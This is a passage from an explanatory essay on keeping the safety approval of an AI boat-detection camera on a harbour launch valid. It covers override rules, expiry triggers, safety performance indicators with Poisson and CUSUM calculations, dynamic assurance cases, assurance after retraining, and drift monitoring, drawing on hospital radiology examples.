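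A fair judgement compares the system with what the crew could do without it. JSP 936 allows an argument that an AI system's risk is no greater than that of the person or technology it replaces, and the American guidebook uses human performance as a baseline where standards for it exist. Missing 20% of boats would be unacceptable on a clear afternoon, but in haze a system with that miss rate may still help a skipper who would miss 30% alone. Someone must have measured both rates to make this comparison.

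There are good reasons to let a commander override the usual limits. The commander can see the harm delay is causing, the people who approve exceptions may be out of reach, and nobody can write rules for every emergency. For the same reasons, American aviation rules let the pilot in command depart from them in an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action, but only as far as the emergency requires. The pilot must send the regulator a written report if it asks for one.

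The argument against letting commanders override a limit on the system is that they know the consequences of delay much better than the chance that the system will work. They can also describe almost any operation as urgent, and the people at risk may have had no say. Successful overrides are misleading too. A system that misses 20% of boats would still detect five out of five about a third of the time, and the crew might conclude that the limit had been too strict.

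Under American rules, the decision to waive the senior review that some weapons need is not made in the field. The deputy secretary of defense can waive it for "urgent military need", according to the Congressional Research Service. A legislative measure summarised by ETO AGORA, an archive of AI laws and proposals, requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about any waiver within 30 days, giving the reason, the system involved and the expected duration. Pressure for speed can also reduce a commander's freedom to decide. In a letter about the update to the directive, Senator Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if a revision shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement over the use of force.

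A narrow override seems defensible. It should cover one mission, end with the emergency, and apply only when nobody with authority can answer in time and going without the system would clearly do more harm than relying on it. The commander should tell the crew that they are outside the assured conditions and report the decision afterwards. If groundings in haze are common in Port B, the owner should prepare for the next one by running silent trials on hazy mornings, with the lookout on deck, rather than improvise each time.

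## Checking that the decision still holds

The owner's decision about Port B depends on a week of readings from the quay, a trial of 299 vessels and one version of the software. That evidence describes the harbour and the launch as they were when it was collected, so the approval needs an expiry date, and somebody has to watch for changes that should end it sooner.

### Why an approval expires

Some changes happen at the site, such as the start of a fishing season. Others happen on board, as when salt builds up on the lens, the camera works loose on its mount, or the skipper starts to assume the water is clear whenever the system gives no alert. The supplier may also replace the model overnight.

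*State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes such changes at the Mayo Clinic, which monitors 17 radiology algorithms that together run more than 10,000 times a week. One algorithm stopped running because somebody had changed the description of a type of scan, and the software that forwards scans no longer recognised it. Another failed more and more often during 2024. Each failure looked different until the annual review traced many of them to large images and thin slices from new scanners. A new user also mistakenly recorded verdicts on one algorithm's results while working with another's. The models hadn't changed in any of these cases.

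Settings can change unannounced. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* covered 498 breast-screening machines in the UK and found that image processing and software versions varied between sites and over time. It didn't measure the effect on AI, but another paper reports in its title that *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*. Suppliers also update the AI products regularly, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* notes. An update may improve the average result but make the system worse at detecting canoes, so the owner should ask for notice of every update and the right to delay it.

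### Events that should reopen the decision

The owner can put a list like this on the same page as the decision:

- The supplier updates the model or changes a threshold.
- Somebody repairs, moves or replaces the camera.
- A new type of craft appears, or the share of canoes rises well above the 4% in the trial.
- The port changes its speed limit, its background or its rules on what counts as a vessel.
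- The owner wants different hours, a longer route, a higher speed or no lookout.
- A new skipper takes over, or the current one stops following the routine.
- The launch has a collision or a near miss.
- The developer reports a fault found in another harbour.
- One of the indicators described below passes its limit.
- The expiry date arrives.

When an event reopens the decision, the skipper can usually recheck only the assumptions in the table that the event affects. Zheng and colleagues make a similar distinction for software. An updated component that still meets its contract with the rest of the system may need only local checks, but a change in how the parts divide the work can undermine several claims at once. On the launch, a brighter screen affects only how well the skipper sees warnings, but a new rule that suppresses warnings about distant boats affects the miss rate, the time left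 to act and what the skipper can conclude when there is no warning.

### Indicators tied to claims

A safety performance indicator (SPI) is a measurement with a limit, attached to one claim in the safety case. The term comes from UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, whose latest edition is *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (UL, 2023). The link to a claim makes an SPI more useful than a general statistic such as "warnings per day", which becomes an SPI only when someone can say which claim fails if the number gets too high.

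These are possible indicators for the launch, with invented limits:

| Claim | Indicator | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| The system misses no more than 1% of vessels within 500 metres | Misses among 200 checked sightings a week | Six or more |
| The launch stays within the stated conditions | Trips that continued after the chimney disappeared in haze | Any |
| Traffic resembles the traffic in the trial | Canoes among 200 checked sightings | 16 or more |
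| Warnings leave time to act | Time from a warning until the boats would meet | Under 45 seconds |
| The camera works as it did in the tests | Daily picture of the chimney, compared with the first one | Visibly blurred or out of place |
| The skipper responds to warnings | Share of warnings after which the skipper looked up | Under 90% |
| The launch doesn't endanger other boats | Collisions and near misses | Any |

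The last indicator is "lagging" because it counts harm or near-harm that has already happened. A "leading" indicator, such as a blurred picture, can give an earlier warning. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) points out that UL 4600 doesn't accept lagging indicators alone.

Under the standard's definition, a claim is false if its indicator passes the limit. That is too strong for an indicator based on a sample, since six misses in 200 can happen by bad luck even if the claim is true. Inferring that a claim is true because its indicator is within the limit is weaker still, since Ratiu and colleagues explain that a claim can fail while its indicator stays there. They suggest monitoring the indicators themselves for this problem. If the launch hits a canoe in a week when every leading indicator was normal, the owner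 needs to improve the indicators as well as report the accident.

Somebody must also decide in advance what to do when an indicator passes its limit. Ratiu and colleagues list responses ranging from lower speeds and a smaller permitted area to grounding a whole fleet, and the developer may have to change the software or its training data. After six misses in a week, the launch's skipper should check the log that day, keep the lookout on deck, and not rely on the system until someone has explained the misses.

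### How many misses are too many

Suppose the lookout checks 200 sightings a week. At the claimed miss rate of 1%, the system should miss two on average, but the number will vary. When misses are rare and unrelated, the Poisson formula gives a good approximation of the chance of exactly k misses:

P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

Here λ is the expected number of misses per week, which is 2. The probabilities of zero to five misses add up to 98.3%, so six or more occur in about 1.7% of weeks even when the claim is true. If the true miss rate is 4%, λ is 8 and six or more occur in about 81% of weeks. At a true rate of 2%, they occur in only about 21% of weeks. A limit of six therefore reveals a large deterioration quickly but a small one much more slowly.

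The limit is also poor at detecting a problem with one type of boat. If canoes are 4% of traffic, about eight of every 200 sightings are canoes. A system that missed one canoe in five and 1% of everything else would average about 3.5 misses a week and reach the limit in roughly one week in seven. The lookout should keep a separate running count for canoes.

### Looking every week

The skipper faces a 1.7% chance of a false alarm every week, so the chance of at least one over 52 weeks is 1 − 0.983^52, or about 59%. With six unrelated indicators, each with the same 1.7% chance, there would be a false alarm in almost one week out of ten.

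Raising the limit to seven reduces false alarms, but the system can then get worse for longer before anyone notices. A sequential test does better because it combines evidence from successive weeks and sets its limit to account for repeated checks. One common version is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator* (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the methods suited to live monitoring.

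The skipper can run one on paper. Each week, add the number of misses to a running total and subtract three. If the total falls below zero, reset it to zero. If it reaches five, raise the alarm. With four, five, three and five misses in successive weeks, the total goes to 1, 3, 3 and 5, and the alarm comes in the fourth week although no single week reached six. The average waits for an alarm, starting from a total of zero, are:

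| Rule | True miss rate 1% (false alarm) | True miss rate 2% | True miss rate 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six or more misses in one week | 60 weeks | 4.7 weeks | 1.2 weeks |
| Seven or more misses in one week | 221 weeks | 9.0 weeks | 1.5 weeks |
| Running total reaches five | About 188 weeks | About 5 weeks | About 1.5 weeks |

The running total detects a doubled miss rate almost as fast as the limit of six does, with about a third as many false alarms. Like any rule that can detect a change, it will eventually give a false alarm if it keeps running. These figures assume that misses are unrelated, so one grey canoe that the system misses every morning can set off any of the alarms, though the skipper would want to know about that canoe.

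### Letting measurements update the argument

In a dynamic assurance case, measurements taken while the system is in service change the stated risk or the confidence in a claim, whereas an ordinary safety case stays the same until somebody revises it. *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) presents a version developed at NASA's Ames Research Center. Software computes metrics from direct measurements, compares them with targets and links the result to the relevant part of the argument. In one display, claims turn green, orange or red as the evidence for them changes.

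The method also updates probabilities. Suppose tests produced m events in N runs, giving an estimated probability of p = m/N. In the next k runs, the operator should expect about t = k × p events. If the actual count is no higher than t, rounded to a whole number, p stays the same. Otherwise, the method re-estimates p by pooling the old and new counts.

Suppose the launch's system missed 20 of 2,000 vessels, or 1%, in the developer's tests. It should miss about five of the next 500. If the skipper records nine misses, the new estimate is (20 + 9) / 2,500, or 1.16%. The software then recalculates the risk of an accident, accounting for barriers such as the lookout. If the risk has risen but is still below the target, the owner can strengthen a barrier or accept the increase. If it is above the target, Denney and colleagues advise stopping operation.

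Pooling old and new counts can hide a change in the miss rate after a move. The miss rate in the new harbour was 1.8%, but the pooled estimate barely changed because the 2,000 old tests outweigh the 500 new sightings. The old tests come from Port A, and the question is whether they apply in Port B, so the owner should keep the two ports' counts separate. The rule also reacts to ordinary variation. With an average of five misses, six or more would occur about 38% of the time, so an update shouldn't count as an alarm.

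Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026) deliberately use a faster rule in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*. Confidence rises gradually over weeks without a violation and falls as soon as one occurs. They tried the rule on a system that detects traffic cones at roadworks. The starting evidence was a test in which the detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106. A video frame counted as a violation if the detector missed too large a share of the nearby cones. The frames came from a simulator that recorded where every cone was. A launch has no such record, so its confidence figure could be no more reliable than the lookout's log.

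*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) connects the argument to formal verification, which uses mathematics to check every behaviour that a model of the system allows. In the proposed design, a claim reopens when a monitor detects a broken assumption or when confidence falls below a set level, such as 0.95. Engineers then sort the affected claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, and use a cost estimate attached to each claim to plan the new evidence. The researchers have built the part used before deployment, but the stages for operation and later changes remain a proposal. Their software rewrites the matching part of the argument when certain verification results change, and they demonstrated it on an illustrative example of a robot that inspects a nuclear store.

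None of these three works reports a dynamic case in routine service. Denney and colleagues used aircraft taxiing and landing as examples, with metrics connected to simulations. In the wider field, *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of monitoring, auditing and related controls, and found many proposed designs and prototypes but fewer evaluations in realistic production or over long periods. The Mayo Clinic does use control charts, weekly counts and annual reviews on working systems. People there read the charts and decide what to do, which is also sensible for a launch.

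### When the developer retrains the model

After reading the lookout's log, the developer may decide to retrain the system on pictures of Port B's canoes. Retraining produces a new model, and even a small change in the training data can alter its behaviour unpredictably. Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues (2023), in *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, note that current practice would therefore require repeating the whole assurance process. They propose transfer assurance, which keeps the parts of the safety case that the change doesn't affect.

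The process has three stages. In the first, during initial development, the developer goes through the assumptions in the safety case and creates monitors for conditions that would invalidate the case. For example, if a speech recogniser was trained only on adult voices, a monitor should detect when a child speaks. In the second, when a monitor detects a change, people who understand the case write a change impact report. They may decide that a new operating restriction is enough and leave the model unchanged. If a restriction isn't enough, the third stage is to retrain the model, repeat the affected parts of AMLAS and update the monitors.

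Retraining can also be partial, as in transfer learning, where the developer freezes large parts of a network and trains the rest on new data. Picardi and colleagues suggest that the developer would have to justify the new data and its labels, but may not need to do new assurance work on the old data and the frozen parts.

Applied to the launch, the division might look like this:

| Part of the argument | After retraining on canoes |
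|---|---|
| Camera, mounting and housing | Keep, if nobody has changed them |
| Time the skipper needs to react | Keep, if speeds are the same |
| Records of how the developer collected and labelled Port A's pictures | Keep |
| Collection and labelling of Port B's pictures | Show for the first time |
| Miss rate for motorboats and other familiar craft | Show again |
| Miss rate for canoes | Show on canoes that the developer didn't use in training |
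| OOD detector's threshold | Set again if the detector reads the model's internal values |
| Skipper's practice recordings | Replace, because the mistakes may be different |

The row on motorboats is easy to skip, but it matters because the retrained part of the network can turn the same internal values from the frozen part into a different result. The developer can rerun the held-back recordings from Port A with little effort, and a fall in performance there would show that retraining on canoes had made the model worse at something else. The owner also needs to run a new silent trial in Port B, since the earlier one tested the old model.

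Picardi and colleagues present this as a concept. They have no strategy yet for partly assuring a model that learns in steps, and no guidance on whether to gather data, relabel it or restrict the model's use. A supplier who says that "only the last layer changed" hasn't shown that the old results still apply.

### Whether drift in the inputs predicts a loss of accuracy

Checking sightings takes work, so an owner could monitor only the pictures, as batch OOD tests do, and check accuracy when they change. Hospital studies give mixed support for this approach.

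*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (2024), by Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, used 239,235 chest X-rays taken before and after COVID-19 arrived in Mississauga, Canada. A drift detector that used both the images and the model's outputs detected the first wave late. The model's overall score for ranking sick patients above healthy ones hardly changed, so the inputs had drifted without a visible loss of accuracy on the conditions the model was meant to detect.

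The detector also needed a lot of data. When the researchers artificially raised the share of men, it flagged a 40% increase with 4,000 images but flagged nothing with 500. At 200 sightings a week, the launch would take 20 weeks to collect 4,000. The detector's sensitivity also varied with the patients' age. It flagged a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35 but needed a 30% increase in those over 65, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

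Other studies did find drift and lower accuracy together. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) examined a model that predicts deaths in hospital, using records of 143,049 patients in seven Toronto hospitals. When one hospital changed how often it ran two blood tests, a detector flagged the shifts and the model did worse for several groups, including patients with respiratory disease. But the detector found no shift when two hospitals upgraded a third test, for heart damage. Fernández-Narro and colleagues found that a change in the coding of diagnoses was associated with worse predictions in an American hospital's records. They had only 12 yearly batches, and the dates could be off by a year, so the association provides little evidence of how much warning a monitor would give.

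A detector can also correctly detect a change that makes little difference. *A global log for medical AI* reports that in 2023 a monitor at Clalit, an Israeli health service, detected a shift in one blood test. The paper says a shift in a more important input could have affected the model's predictions, which implies that this one did not.

The choice of accuracy measure matters as well, because a score for how well a system ranks cases can miss a threshold that no longer fits. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran Google's mammography system silently at 12 sites in London. It ranked cancers above healthy cases as well as before, with a score of 0.98 out of 1. But it would have recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8%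 and 5.3% respectively. The developers had set the threshold on images from about eight years earlier, and newer machines were one likely cause of the higher recall rates. Resetting the threshold lowered the rates to 6.7% and 10%.

Drift in the inputs is therefore a reason to check accuracy, and Kore and colleagues recommend using it that way where correct answers are hard to get. Accuracy is still worth checking when the inputs haven't drifted, because a change such as a new rule on fishing rafts doesn't show in the pictures.

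### Where the right answers come from

Hospitals often have to wait to learn the correct answers. Kelly and colleagues followed women in their earlier study for 39 months to find cancers that screening had missed. In the London trial, they used the recall rate as a stand-in after two weeks. This rate showed the excess recalls but not how many cancers the system was missing.

A faster source is the specialist's own conclusion. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by five radiology societies, suggests comparing the AI's output with the radiologist's final report. This works best if the radiologist reaches a conclusion before seeing the output, since a wrong AI result can lead them to make the same mistake. At the Mayo Clinic, specialists correct the outlines that three of the algorithms draw around organs and other structures, and the team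 compares the originals with the corrected versions, which the hospital needs anyway.

*Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* points out that if software reports normal X-rays without a radiologist, the usual audits of disagreements between readers are no longer possible. It suggests that radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays that the software called normal.

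The launch will face the same problem if the canoe count justifies sending the lookout home. The owner can then save the camera's video and pay somebody to review randomly chosen hours without seeing the warnings. If 40 vessels pass in an hour, five hours of video provide the week's 200 sightings. The reviewer can't find a canoe that the camera failed to show, so the owner should still put a lookout on deck for a few randomly chosen trips each month and compare the lookout's log with the video.
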